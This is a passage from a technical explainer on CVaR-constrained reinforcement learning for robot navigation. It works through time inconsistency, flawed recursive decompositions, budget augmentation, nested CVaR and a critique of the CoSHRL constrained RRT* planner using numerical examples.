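| Slippery route: mean | 1 | 10 |
| Detour: mean | 1.2 | 12 |
| Slippery route: CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 10 | 100 |
| Detour: CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 12 | 12 |

The slippery route has a lower mean cost than the detour, whether measured at the start or at the doorway. Its CVaR is also lower when measured at the start, because only 1% of all crossings cost 100, but far higher when measured at the doorway. If the robot plans at the start to take the slippery route and then applies the same $\alpha$ again at the doorway, it will switch to the detour, although nothing unexpected has happened.

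This is time inconsistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time-consistent if, at every stage and after any history, the rest of the policy is still optimal. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives a matching definition for risk measures, which requires that if two plans incur the same loss now and one is no riskier from the next stage on, it is also no riskier from now on. CVaR fails this test in the doorway example because the two plans are identical up to the doorway, and the detour has the lower CVaR from there but the higher CVaR overall.

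CVaR is inconsistent over time for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the mean and the worst case are the only risk measures that are consistent over time, depend only on the distribution of the total, and are coherent, meaning they satisfy a standard set of axioms. CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

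The limit $K$ applies to the whole crossing as assessed at the start, so the robot should stick to the plan it made then. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a paper on financial risk, calls this precommitment. An agent like WCSAC, which applies the same $\alpha$ and a similar limit in every state, would have to take the detour even though $K$ allows the slippery route.

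### A tail fraction that changes at each step

CVaR gives the right answer at the doorway if $\alpha$ changes on the way there. Every crossing with a cost passes through the doorway, and exactly a tenth of all crossings do. The tail of the whole task can therefore consist of all the crossings that reach the doorway, so the right $\alpha$ there is 1. At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR is the mean, and the slippery route has a lower mean cost than the detour, 10 compared with 12.

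Pflug and Pichler found the general rule. Suppose the next state is $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the fraction of episodes through $i$ that belong to the tail. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_i}(C \mid i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i\,\alpha_i = \alpha,$$

with each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. The constraint keeps the total size of the tail at $\alpha$, and the maximum finds the worst way to divide that tail among the next states.

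An example shows why this works for a fixed policy. With 1,000 recorded crossings and $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 100. Suppose we group the crossings by next state and select 100 in total by taking the worst few from each group. No selection can have a higher average than the worst 100 overall, and one selection is exactly those 100, so the highest average over all selections is CVaR. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a short general proof.

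Repeating the split at each step produces a recursion like the Bellman equation, except that the state includes the current tail fraction. This fraction can't be set in advance because it depends on the costs of the other outcomes that could have occurred. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging* cites Godin's result that, under technical conditions, the whole-episode objective is consistent with a CVaR whose $\alpha$ varies over time, but adds that the right sequence of $\alpha$ values is hard to derive.

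### Why the recursion fails for optimisation

Chow and colleagues turned this recursion into an optimisation algorithm in the same work that linked CVaR to an adversary. It stores a value $V(s,y)$ for each state $s$ and tail fraction $y$. Without discounting, the update is

$$V(s,y) \leftarrow \min_a \left[c(s,a) + \max_{y_1,\dots,y_m} \frac{1}{y}\sum_i p_i\,y_i\,V(i,y_i)\right],$$

where the $y_i$ satisfy $\sum_i p_i y_i = y$. Since $y$ can be any number between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses a grid of values and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues claimed that a fine enough grid would give the optimal policy for every $\alpha$ in a single computation. Hau and colleagues prove that this is false, however fine the grid.

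Their counterexample has one random starting state and one decision. They state it in rewards, and subtracting each reward from 100 gives a version in costs for the robot. Half the time the robot starts in the south wing, where the crossing always has a cost of 90. Otherwise it starts in the north wing, where it can take a shortcut, with a cost of 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, or a detour, with a cost of 100 every time. The tail is the worst half of crossings ($\alpha = 0.5$).

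With the shortcut, 20% of all crossings cost 150, 50% cost 90 and 30% cost nothing. The worst half contains all the crossings at 150 and some of those at 90, so its average is $(0.2 \times 150 + 0.3 \times 90)/0.5 = 114$. With the detour, the worst half is all the northern crossings, and CVaR is 100. Choosing at random between the two doesn't help, so the best achievable CVaR is 100.

Let $w$ be the share of the tail that comes from the north wing. In this example, $w$ is also the tail fraction within that wing. The table gives the average tail cost for several divisions of the tail.

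| $w$ | Shortcut | Detour | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 98 | 78 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

A policy's true CVaR is the highest number in its column, 114 for the shortcut and 100 for the detour. The correct calculation finds these two maxima and then picks the smaller. The algorithm does the opposite. It first picks the cheaper action for each value of $w$, and then finds the highest number in the last column, which is 96. In symbols,

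$$\min_\pi \max_w f(\pi,w) = 100 \quad \text{but} \quad \max_w \min_\pi f(\pi,w) = 96 .$$

The swap lets the robot choose its action after it learns how the tail divides. At $w = 1$ it would switch to the shortcut, so the algorithm never counts the detour's full cost of 100. A real policy must fix how it acts in the north wing before the worst crossings are known. A finer grid doesn't remove the error, because 96 is the exact answer to the swapped problem. With a limit of 98, the algorithm would report that a tail-safe policy exists when none does.

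The resulting policy can be bad too. In another example by Hau and colleagues, stated in rewards, the algorithm predicts an average of 100 in the worst half of cases, but the action it picks delivers 0. A different action would have delivered 50. They show that changing one reward can make this loss arbitrarily large. They name six papers whose claims of optimality fail for this reason, and the method had also been used in motion planning for automated cars.

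VaR does not have this problem. The VaR of the total cost is the lowest level achievable by dividing the permitted violations among the next states. Choosing the policy and dividing the tail are then both minimisations, so they can be done in either order. Hau and colleagues prove that the recursion for VaR gives an optimal policy over any number of steps. A limit on VaR can therefore be divided exactly over time, but it ignores how far violations exceed the limit.

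### No single policy for every tail mass

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure as a conflict between the tail fraction a policy tracks and the true one. In the two-wing example, the algorithm's policy takes the detour when the tracked fraction in the north wing is below 0.6 and the shortcut when it is above. If the robot takes the detour, every northern crossing costs more than any southern one, so the true fraction is 1, which calls for the shortcut. If it takes the shortcut, only the 40% of northern crossings that cost 150 are worse than the southern ones, so the true fraction is 0.4, which calls for the detour. The tracked fraction therefore can't match the true one, whichever action the policy takes.

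Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion never underestimates the tail return of such a policy. For costs, this means any error underestimates the tail cost, so a policy that exceeds a safety limit can appear to meet it. The conflict can't arise if the policy ignores the tail fraction, so the recursion evaluates ordinary fixed policies correctly.

They also rule out using one policy for every $\alpha$. In the example where the algorithm picked the wrong action, the best policies for a starting $\alpha$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 take three different actions in the same state. The tail fraction on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that sees only the state and the fraction cannot choose the best action for each. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each $\alpha$ that matters.

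### Keeping the running cost in the state

An older method avoids these problems by tracking cost instead of the tail fraction. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show that minimising the CVaR of a total cost reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state. If the threshold $\nu$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average of $\max(0, C-\nu)$, and averages obey the Bellman equation. An outer search finds the best $\nu$.

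The agent needs to know its running cost because that determines whether another slippery step adds to the excess over $\nu$. With $\nu = 50$, a robot that has incurred a cost of 10 can take 40 more slippery steps before the excess begins, whereas one that has already reached 50 adds to the excess with every further slippery step. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards. The agent starts with a threshold and subtracts each reward from it during the episode. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the remaining threshold is optimal. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar construction for other risk measures of the total cost.

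This method gives the correct answer for the two wings. At $\nu = 100$ the detour never exceeds the threshold, so the formula gives 100, and no other threshold gives a lower value. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexamples don't affect algorithms that track the running total.

Godbout and Durand say these algorithms are limited to a single $\alpha$. That seems too strict if the aim is only to minimise CVaR, because $\alpha$ affects the outer search for $\nu$ but not the inner problem. A table of solutions for every $\nu$ therefore works for every $\alpha$. In the north wing, the robot should take the shortcut if $\nu$ is below about 67 and the detour if it is above. At $\alpha = 0.5$, any $\nu$ from 90 to 100 is optimal, so the robot takes the detour. At $\alpha = 1$, the optimal $\nu$ is 0, so it takes the shortcut.

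Adding the running cost to the state makes the problem much larger. If the robot can be in 1,000 positions and its running cost can be any whole number up to 1,000, there are about a million combinations. If costs aren't whole numbers, the extra variable is continuous, and it has no natural upper bound, whereas a tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1. A neural network can take the running cost as one more input, but it still has to learn from experience how the best action changes with that cost, and many combinations of position and running cost seldom occur.

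*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that feedback is also sparse because few episodes pass the threshold $\nu$. It also describes a recent method by Kim and Min that learns a tail value and a tail probability without using the running total.

Some tasks don't need the extra variable. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) considers problems in which an agent only decides when to stop and receives a single payoff that depends on the state and time at that moment. Because no payoff accumulates before the agent stops, it needs only the current state and time, given the right $\nu$. A robot that can incur costs anywhere in the building still needs the extra variable.

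### Penalising an overspent budget

The agent can also track how much of the cost limit remains, as the navigation method VIA does. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds this remaining budget to the state and reshapes the objective, so that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. The method is meant to keep every episode within the limit, not just the tail average. It can also generalise across limits, since changing the limit only changes the starting budget.

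The size and form of the penalty determine which kind of limit the agent obeys. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) work this out in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* for a state that includes the accumulated cost. Suppose the fastest policy takes 300 steps on average and the fastest one that never exceeds a cost of 25 takes 400. The rewards are −300 and −400, so the robot can gain at most 100 on average by exceeding the limit. If each crossing that exceeds the limit is penalized by $\lambda$ times its total cost, the penalty at $\lambda = 40$ is more than 1,000. An optimal policy can't exceed the limit in more than 10% of crossings, because the expected penalty would be larger than the possible gain. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the limit comes to apply to every crossing.

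Jiang and colleagues also consider a penalty on the excess alone, $\lambda\max(0, C-K)$, and describe the result as a CVaR constraint. Strictly speaking, it limits the average excess over $K$, not CVaR. By the same argument as before, the average excess is at most $100/\lambda$, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with $\nu = K$ gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le K + \frac{100}{\alpha\lambda}.$$

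At $\alpha = 0.1$ this guarantees a CVaR of at most 50 for $\lambda = 40$, and 26 for $\lambda = 1{,}000$. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 without forbidding all violations, the agent should measure the excess from a budget below 25. With a budget of 10, for example, an average excess of at most 1.5 keeps CVaR to at most $10 + 1.5/0.1 = 25$. The right budget for a tail limit is therefore usually lower than the limit, and some episodes may exceed the budget.

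An agent can use its remaining budget to judge when to be careful, but it still has to learn how to act carefully. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests in environments with hazards, adding the remaining budget as an input was not enough to make an agent tail-safe.

### Applying CVaR afresh at each step

The third way to restore a recursion is to change the quantity under the limit. Nested CVaR applies the measure again at every step, with the same $\alpha$:

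$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Bigl(c_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(c_2 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c_3 + \cdots)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where each inner CVaR depends on the state the agent has reached by then. This is consistent over time by construction, and the agent needs to remember neither its running cost nor a tail fraction.

In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) use nested risk measures for both the objective and the constraints, with a Mars rover as their example. Their algorithm computes a policy that depends only on the current state, which they consider convenient for real robots. The algorithm solves an approximation that gives a lower bound on the best achievable risk, so the policy may not be optimal.

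Nested CVaR can be far from the CVaR of the total. On the slippery route beyond the doorway, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100. Since one crossing in ten reaches the doorway, applying CVaR again at the start also gives 100, but the CVaR of the total is 10. The nested measure averages over the worst tenth of the worst tenth, which is 1% of all crossings.

In the adversary interpretation, ordinary CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the adversary a single factor of 10 to divide over all the steps of an episode. The nested version allows a factor of 10 at every step, so two bad steps in a row can become 100 times as likely. Chow and colleagues call the nested version very conservative because the worst can happen at each time step.

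Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent learns what will happen. Suppose a single random event at the start, with a probability of 1%, gives the crossing a cost of 100. Nested CVaR is then 10, the same as ordinary CVaR. If the cost of 100 instead requires two independent events in sequence, each with a probability of 10%, nested CVaR is 100, although the distribution of the total cost is the same. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes this drawback. Nearly all measures that restore the recursion in this way depend on more than the distribution of the total cost.

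Nested CVaR can underestimate the true tail risk. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the robot starts in the west or the east wing with equal probability. Crossing the west wing costs 100 with probability 0.25, and crossing the east wing costs 80 with probability 0.75. Otherwise the crossing costs nothing. CVaR is 50 in the west and 80 in the east, so applying CVaR again at the start gives 80. But the worst half of all crossings consists of the 12.5% that cost 100 and the 37.5% that cost 80, so the true CVaR is their average, 85. This policy would therefore satisfy a limit of 82 on nested CVaR while exceeding the same limit on true CVaR.

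### Adding up the costs of subtasks

A hierarchical agent makes only a few upper-level decisions per episode. With ten subtasks and a running cost rounded to multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, the upper level has 110 combinations of subtask and running cost to consider. Tracking the running cost at this level therefore takes much less computation than tracking it at every elementary step. But the upper level also has to predict the combined cost of the next subtasks.

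If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the costs of the subtasks, their means add up exactly, whether or not the subtasks tend to go wrong together. For CVaR there is only an inequality:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_1 + \cdots + C_n) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_1) + \cdots + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_n).$$

This property is called subadditivity. It holds because, in the worst tenth of crossings by total cost, a given subtask costs on average no more than it does in its own worst tenth. Adding up over the subtasks gives the inequality. Subadditivity also follows from two of the coherence axioms that Ahmadi and colleagues list. Convexity means that an equal blend of two costs is no riskier than the average of their risks, and positive homogeneity means that doubling a cost doubles its risk.

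The sum of the subtasks' CVaRs can be much larger than the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose a crossing has ten subtasks, each with a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each subtask has a CVaR of 10, so the sum is 100. The CVaR of the total depends on how much the subtasks' failures coincide.

If the failures are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. The tail then consists of the roughly 7.0% of crossings with three or more failures and another 3.0% of crossings with exactly two, which gives a CVaR of about 28.5. If one cause makes all ten subtasks fail together, a tenth of all crossings cost 100 and CVaR is 100. The table adds two other cases with the same failure rate for every subtask.

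| How failures coincide | Mean | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one subtask fails in every crossing | 10 | 10 |
| Independent | 10 | 28.5 |
| All fail together in 2% of crossings, otherwise independent | 10 | 40.8 |
| All fail together or none does | 10 | 100 |

Tests of each subtask on its own can't distinguish these cases, since every subtask costs 10 in 10% of trials in all four.

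VaR is worse than CVaR here because it isn't subadditive. Each subtask has a VaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so the subtask VaRs add up to 0, but the VaR of the total is 20 when the failures are independent. A planner that added up VaRs would approve a route on which almost two thirds of crossings incur a cost.

Averaging the skills' CVaRs is also misleading when the upper level chooses between skills at random. Suppose one skill incurs a cost of 100 in 20% of episodes and another never incurs any. Their CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.1$ are 100 and 0. An upper level that picks each half the time incurs a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, so its CVaR is 100 rather than the average of 50. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* notes that CVaR, unlike the mean, is not linear in such mixtures. Any error in the average makes it too low, because the worst tenth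 of the mixture's episodes then includes more than an equal share from the worse skill.

### Three ways to share a limit

If the subtasks' tail limits add up to $K$ and each subtask meets its own, the whole episode meets $K$, because subadditivity holds however the failures coincide. But dividing the limit this way can waste much of it. With $K = 30$, each of the ten subtasks gets a limit of 3. A subtask that has a cost of 10 with probability $p$ has a CVaR of $100p$ when $p$ is at most 0.1, so the robot has to cut every subtask's failure rate from 10% to 3%. If the failures are independent, this lowers the whole episode's CVaR from 28.5, which already met the limit of 30, to about 13.7. The extra safety usually takes more time, through longer detours or slower driving.

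Several tail limits are also hard to handle at once. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff* studies two kinds of payoff, the value of the first target an agent reaches and its average reward over an endless run. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether any policy meets a single CVaR limit, but with several limits on different payoffs the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Limits on expected payoffs don't cause this difficulty. Fixed separate limits for the subtasks may still be manageable, since each lower-level policy can train on its own, but someone first has to decide how to divide $K$.

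An upper level can instead combine the full cost distributions of the subtasks as if they were independent, as some waypoint planners do. If they are independent, this gives the correct CVaR of 28.5, which uses nearly all of a limit of 30. The planner would still calculate 28.5 if a common cause made subtasks fail together, but the true CVaR would be higher. It would be 40.8 if all ten failed together in just 2% of crossings, and 100, more than three times the limit, if they always failed together.

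For a robot, common causes include a worn tyre or a wet floor, which affects every subtask in the crossing. A difficult layout, which probably caused the flat agents' worst episodes, can affect several trips at once. If the planner can observe the cause, it can use one set of distributions for wet floors and another for dry ones, then combine the two totals. It can't account in this way for a cause that it can't observe or that never occurred while it was collecting data.

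By passing down the remaining budget, the upper level can handle failures with a common cause without having to predict them. Suppose it starts with a budget of 30 and subtracts the actual cost after each subtask. Three failures use up the budget, and the lower level then has to finish the remaining subtasks without adding any cost, perhaps by taking long detours. If it can always do this, the total cost of a crossing never exceeds 30, so CVaR is at most 30 even if all the subtasks would otherwise fail together. When failures are independent, the robot uses up its budget in only 7% of crossings, often near the end, and otherwise drives as usual.

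This demands much more of the lower level, which must stay within any budget it receives, including zero. A policy trained under one fixed limit may not have learned to act under a smaller one, so it needs the remaining budget as an input and training across the whole range of budgets. Some subtasks may also be impossible to finish at zero cost. If every way through the last doorway costs at least 10, a robot that arrives with a budget of 5 can't get through without exceeding it. The upper level therefore has to reserve 10 from the start, which requires an estimate of the lowest cost at which the lower level can finish from each waypoint.

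## Searching for waypoints within a tail limit

Lu and colleagues' agent, CoSHRL (constrained search with hierarchical reinforcement learning), handles the cost limit entirely at the upper level. The lower level takes the shortest path to nearby points and has no information about the limit. The upper level plans the whole route before the robot sets off. It predicts the distribution of the route's total cost and accepts the route only if the CVaR of that cost is at most $K$.

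The upper level plans once, from the start, and the agent never reapplies the limit partway through the crossing, so the time inconsistency of CVaR causes no problem here.

### A lower level that ignores cost

The lower level trains on pairs of nearby points from all over the state space, one as the start and the other as the goal. The reward is −1 per step, so the best policy takes the fewest steps. If $V(s,s')$ is the expected reward for getting from $s$ to $s'$, then $-V(s,s')$ is the length of the shortest path between them, including any detour around walls.

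The network learns a distribution of path lengths over a fixed set of bins, like the critics that use bins for cost. The planner uses only the mean length, but Lu and colleagues report that learning the distribution and then averaging it gives a better estimate of the mean.

Suppose there are four bins, for 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more steps. At the goal, all the probability is in the first bin. Elsewhere, the training target is the next state's distribution moved one bin to the right, except that probability already in the last bin stays there. If the next state has probabilities (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the target is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Training then reduces the mismatch between the network's output and this target, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

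The policy stays fixed after this stage. The planner needs estimates for pairs of points rather than actions, so a new network learns the distribution of path lengths for each pair under this policy. Another network learns the distribution of costs under the same policy. Its targets are computed the same way, except that the distribution shifts by the cost of the step instead of by 1.

The policy ignores cost. If the floor between two points is slippery, the robot drives straight over it, and the cost network learns the usual cost of doing so. To avoid a hazard, the planner has to choose waypoints whose connecting hops go around it. Neither the policy nor the cost estimates depend on $K$ or $\alpha$, so the same lower level works with any limit. But the robot has only one way of driving, so it can't be more careful on a risky hop.

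### Growing a tree of routes

There are infinitely many possible lists of waypoints, so the upper level searches by random sampling. The search builds on the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a standard method for planning robot motion. The tree starts as a single node at the robot's position. In each round, the algorithm draws a random point in the free space, finds the nearest node in the tree, and moves from that node towards the point by at most a set distance $\eta$. If no wall is in the way, the end of this move becomes a new node, with the nearest node as its parent. Most of the unexplored space is closest to nodes at the edge of the tree, so the tree spreads quickly. Once a node lands near the goal, the algorithm finds a path by following the parents back to the start.

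This path is usually crooked, and more sampling doesn't straighten it. Karaman and Frazzoli (2010) proved that, under mild conditions, the best path in an RRT converges with probability 1 to a suboptimal path. A node never changes its parent, so a poor early connection affects every path through it.

Their improved version, RRT*, looks at all the nodes within a certain radius of the new one and picks the parent that gives the shortest path from the start. It then rewires the tree by making the new node the parent of any neighbour whose path from the start would be shorter through it. Suppose a neighbour's path is 12 steps long. If the new node is 5 steps from the start and 4 steps from the neighbour, the new node becomes the neighbour's parent and the path shrinks to 9 steps.

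The radius shrinks as the number of nodes $n$ grows:

$$r(n) = \gamma\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the space and $\gamma$ is a constant. In an empty hall 60 metres square, with the smallest $\gamma$ that Lu and colleagues' theorem allows, the radius is 4.9 metres at 1,000 nodes and 1.8 metres at 10,000. A new node then has about 21 neighbours in the first case and 28 in the second, so the work per round grows slowly.

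CoSHRL uses a variant, Informed RRT*, that samples only points that could be on a shorter path than the best one found so far. If that best path has length $L$, these are the points whose straight-line distances to the start and the goal add up to less than $L$. In two dimensions they form an ellipse. If the start and goal are 40 metres apart and the best path so far is 50 metres long, the ellipse is 50 metres long and 30 metres wide, with an area of about 1,180 square metres. Finding a path of 41 metres would reduce the area to about 290 square metres. Restricting the search to the ellipse remains valid under a cost limit, since every shorter path lies inside it, whatever the path's cost.

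### The two algorithms

The upper level, ConstrainedRRT*, measures path length by $-V$ and checks the cost whenever it adds an edge to the tree. It doesn't test for walls separately, because $-V$ is already the distance around them. Each round has six steps.

1. Draw a random point inside the ellipse (or anywhere, if there is no solution yet) and move towards it from the nearest node by at most the smaller of $r(n)$ and $\eta$. This gives a candidate node. The cap $\eta$ keeps hops short, because the learned distances are accurate only nearby.
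2. Find all the nodes within the same distance of the candidate.
3. Discard those from which a hop to the candidate would fail the cost check. Among the rest, choose the one that gives the candidate the shortest path from the start.
4. Add the candidate to the tree with that node as its parent. If no node passed the check, leave the candidate out.
5. For each nearby node, see whether a path through the candidate would be shorter than its present one. If so, and if the new path passes the cost check, change the node's parent to the candidate.
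6. If the candidate is near the goal, trace its parents back to the start and store the path.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the shortest stored path.

A second, shorter algorithm checks the cost. It starts with the cost distribution of the proposed hop and adds the distribution of each earlier hop on the path, working back from the parent to the start. It then computes the CVaR of the total and accepts the hop if the CVaR is at most $K$. In an illustration by Lu and colleagues, a direct hop from node C to node E fails the check, so the tree reaches E through node D instead.

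Adding two distributions in this way is called convolution. If $X$ is the cost of the path so far and $Y$ the cost of the new hop, and the two are independent, then

$$\Pr(X+Y=k) = \sum_j \Pr(X=j)\,\Pr(Y=k-j).$$

Suppose the path so far costs 0 with probability 0.7, 2 with probability 0.2 and 4 with probability 0.1, and the new hop costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. Each cell of the table gives a total cost and its probability, the product of the path and hop probabilities.

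| | Hop costs 0 | Hop costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Path costs 0 | 0, with probability 0.56 | 3, with probability 0.14 |
| Path costs 2 | 2, with probability 0.16 | 5, with probability 0.04 |
| Path costs 4 | 4, with probability 0.08 | 7, with probability 0.02 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the tail consists of the 2% of crossings that cost 7, the 4% that cost 5, and half of the 8% that cost 4. CVaR is therefore $(0.02 \times 7 + 0.04 \times 5 + 0.04 \times 4)/0.1 = 5$, so the hop passes under a limit of 6. Adding the separate CVaRs, 4 for the path and 3 for the hop, would have given 7 and ruled out the hop.

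The check can safely reject a partial path because costs are never negative, so further hops can't lower its CVaR. But a partial path that passes may have no continuation within the limit.

### A graph of past states

CoSHRL's closest predecessor is SORB (search on the replay buffer), which also combines a planner with a lower level that learns distances between nearby states. As Lu and colleagues describe it, SORB takes its nodes from the replay buffer, which stores states the agent visited in training. It connects every pair of nodes, uses the learned distances as edge lengths, and finds the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm. SORB has no cost estimates and can't enforce a limit. PALMER, a later planner that uses RRT*, can't enforce one either, and it needs a large dataset covering the whole environment.

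Lu and colleagues have three other criticisms of SORB. The stored states may be badly placed for the route, a fixed set of nodes may not include the best route, and the work grows as $N^2$ for $N$ nodes, compared with $N \log N$ for their own search. At 1,000 nodes, this would be about a million operations compared with ten thousand, but the second figure doesn't seem to include the cost checks, each of which goes back to the start. Storing the total cost distribution at every node would avoid most of this work, but rewiring a node would then mean updating every node beyond it.

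SORB's use of past states also has an advantage, since the agent has been to every node. CoSHRL has to draw new states at random, which is easy if a state is a position on a floor plan. But if a state is a camera image, a random array of pixels almost never shows a real place.

### The theorem

Lu and colleagues prove that their search is asymptotically optimal with constraints. Let $R^*$ be the highest reward of any path within the limit, $Y_n$ the reward of the best path that the search has found after $n$ rounds, and $Z_n$ the cost of that path, in whichever form the limit applies to. The definition requires that

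$$\Pr\Bigl(\limsup_{n\to\infty} Y_n = R^*\Bigr) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z_n \le K .$$

The second condition holds for every $n$, because the search may stop at any time and its answer still has to meet the limit. The theorem requires the constant in the radius to satisfy

$$\gamma \ \ge\ \left(2\Bigl(1+\frac1d\Bigr)\right)^{1/d}\left(\frac{\mu(S_{\text{free}})}{\tau_d}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $\mu(S_{\text{free}})$ is the volume of the space outside obstacles and $\tau_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

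The theorem also assumes that the learned $-V$ is the exact length of the shortest path, and therefore a proper measure of distance. This requires, among other things, that the way back is as long as the way there, which is reasonable for a robot that can roll in any direction but not for a car on one-way streets. The theorem further assumes that as paths get closer to the best route, their reward and cost approach those of the best route. Some of these paths must also stay at least a small distance away from every obstacle, because random sampling would otherwise have no chance of finding a usable route.

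One of these conditions is slightly too weak because it allows the nearby paths to cost a tiny amount more than $K$, while the cost check allows no excess. Suppose a hazard fills a passage from wall to wall, cost grows with the distance driven on it, and a straight crossing costs exactly $K$. Any randomly sampled path is a little crooked, so it costs more than $K$ and the search rejects it. This requires an exact coincidence, so it hardly matters in practice.

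RRT* itself poses a less obvious problem. In *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT*, Solovey, Janson and colleagues (2019) found a gap in the original 2011 proof that RRT* converges to the best path. The proof covers the best path with a row of small balls and requires a sample in each. RRT* can link these samples in sequence only if they arrive in the right order. The proof shows that each pair of neighbouring balls contains two samples in the right order, but the pairs may involve different samples, so they need not form a single chain. Rewiring can't be relied on to reverse a badly ordered chain, because it changes only the neighbours of the newest node.

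Solovey and colleagues give a new proof that uses a larger radius, with an exponent of $1/(d+1)$ instead of $1/d$. With the same constant, the radius on a flat floor would be 2.3 times as large at 1,000 nodes. They don't show that the smaller radius fails, so RRT* may well be optimal with it. But Lu and colleagues use the smaller radius and adapt the original argument, so their proof probably has the same gap.

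### What the limit on the plan doesn't cover

The condition $Z_n \le K$ limits the planned path's cost, as computed from the learned distributions. The robot's actual CVaR can be higher.

The learned distributions contain errors, and the search tends to select routes whose CVaR they underestimate. Suppose the limit is 10 and 20 short routes all have a true CVaR of 12, with each estimate having an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each route has only about a 2% chance of passing the check, but the chance that at least one passes is 37%, and it rises as the search samples more such routes. If a route that passes this way is shorter than the safe ones, the search will return it.

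The plan also assumes that the robot reaches its waypoints. Lu and colleagues expect the lower level to succeed at nearly every hop. If an action goes wrong, the robot sees its new position and tries again, so it should arrive after a few extra steps. The cost network can learn to account for these delays if they also occur in training. But it predicts the cost of a hop that starts at the waypoint. A robot that stops slightly to one side may take a different path on its next hop, perhaps across the edge of a hazard. The lower level also occasionally treats a reachable point as unreachable, and the search may then find no route. Lu and colleagues suggest that the search could trigger further training of the lower level in such cases.

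Convolution also assumes that the costs of different hops are independent. If a shared cause, such as a wet floor, raises the cost of several hops together, the true CVaR can be far higher than the planned one.

Even with perfect estimates, $R^*$ is only the reward of the best fixed route, and a robot that adapts on the way can do better. Suppose a route crosses two slippery patches, each with a cost of 0 or 5 with equal probability, and the second patch has a detour. The CVaR limit is 5 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A fixed route over both patches has a total cost of 10 in a quarter of crossings, so its CVaR is 10 and the planner must always include the detour. A robot that decides after the first patch needs the detour only if that patch had a cost of 5, which happens in half of its crossings, and its total cost never exceeds the limit.

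### Two hazards and one path per node

The search has another weakness, unrelated to estimation. The following test case is not from Lu and colleagues' paper. Two passages lead from the robot's room to a corridor with a charging dock at the far end. The short passage has a slippery strip that costs 4 to cross, and the long passage is dry. Another strip, which costs 3, spans the corridor, so every route to the dock crosses it. These costs are certain, so CVaR equals the cost at every $\alpha$. The limit is 5.

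| First part of the route | Steps to the corridor | Cost so far | Steps to the dock | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passage | 10 | 4 | 20 | 7 |
| Long passage | 16 | 0 | 26 | 3 |

The robot should take the long passage, but each node in the tree has only one parent, and so only one path from the start. For a node in the corridor before the second strip, the path through the short passage has a total cost of 4, which passes the check. It is also six steps shorter than the path through the long passage, so the search keeps it. With enough sampling, every node in this part of the corridor is reached through the short passage. The tree also grows backwards from the corridor into the last three steps of the long passage, because that is the shorter way to reach them. Any hop across the second strip now raises the total to 7, and the check rejects it. The search has discarded the only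 path to the corridor from which the robot could continue to the dock.

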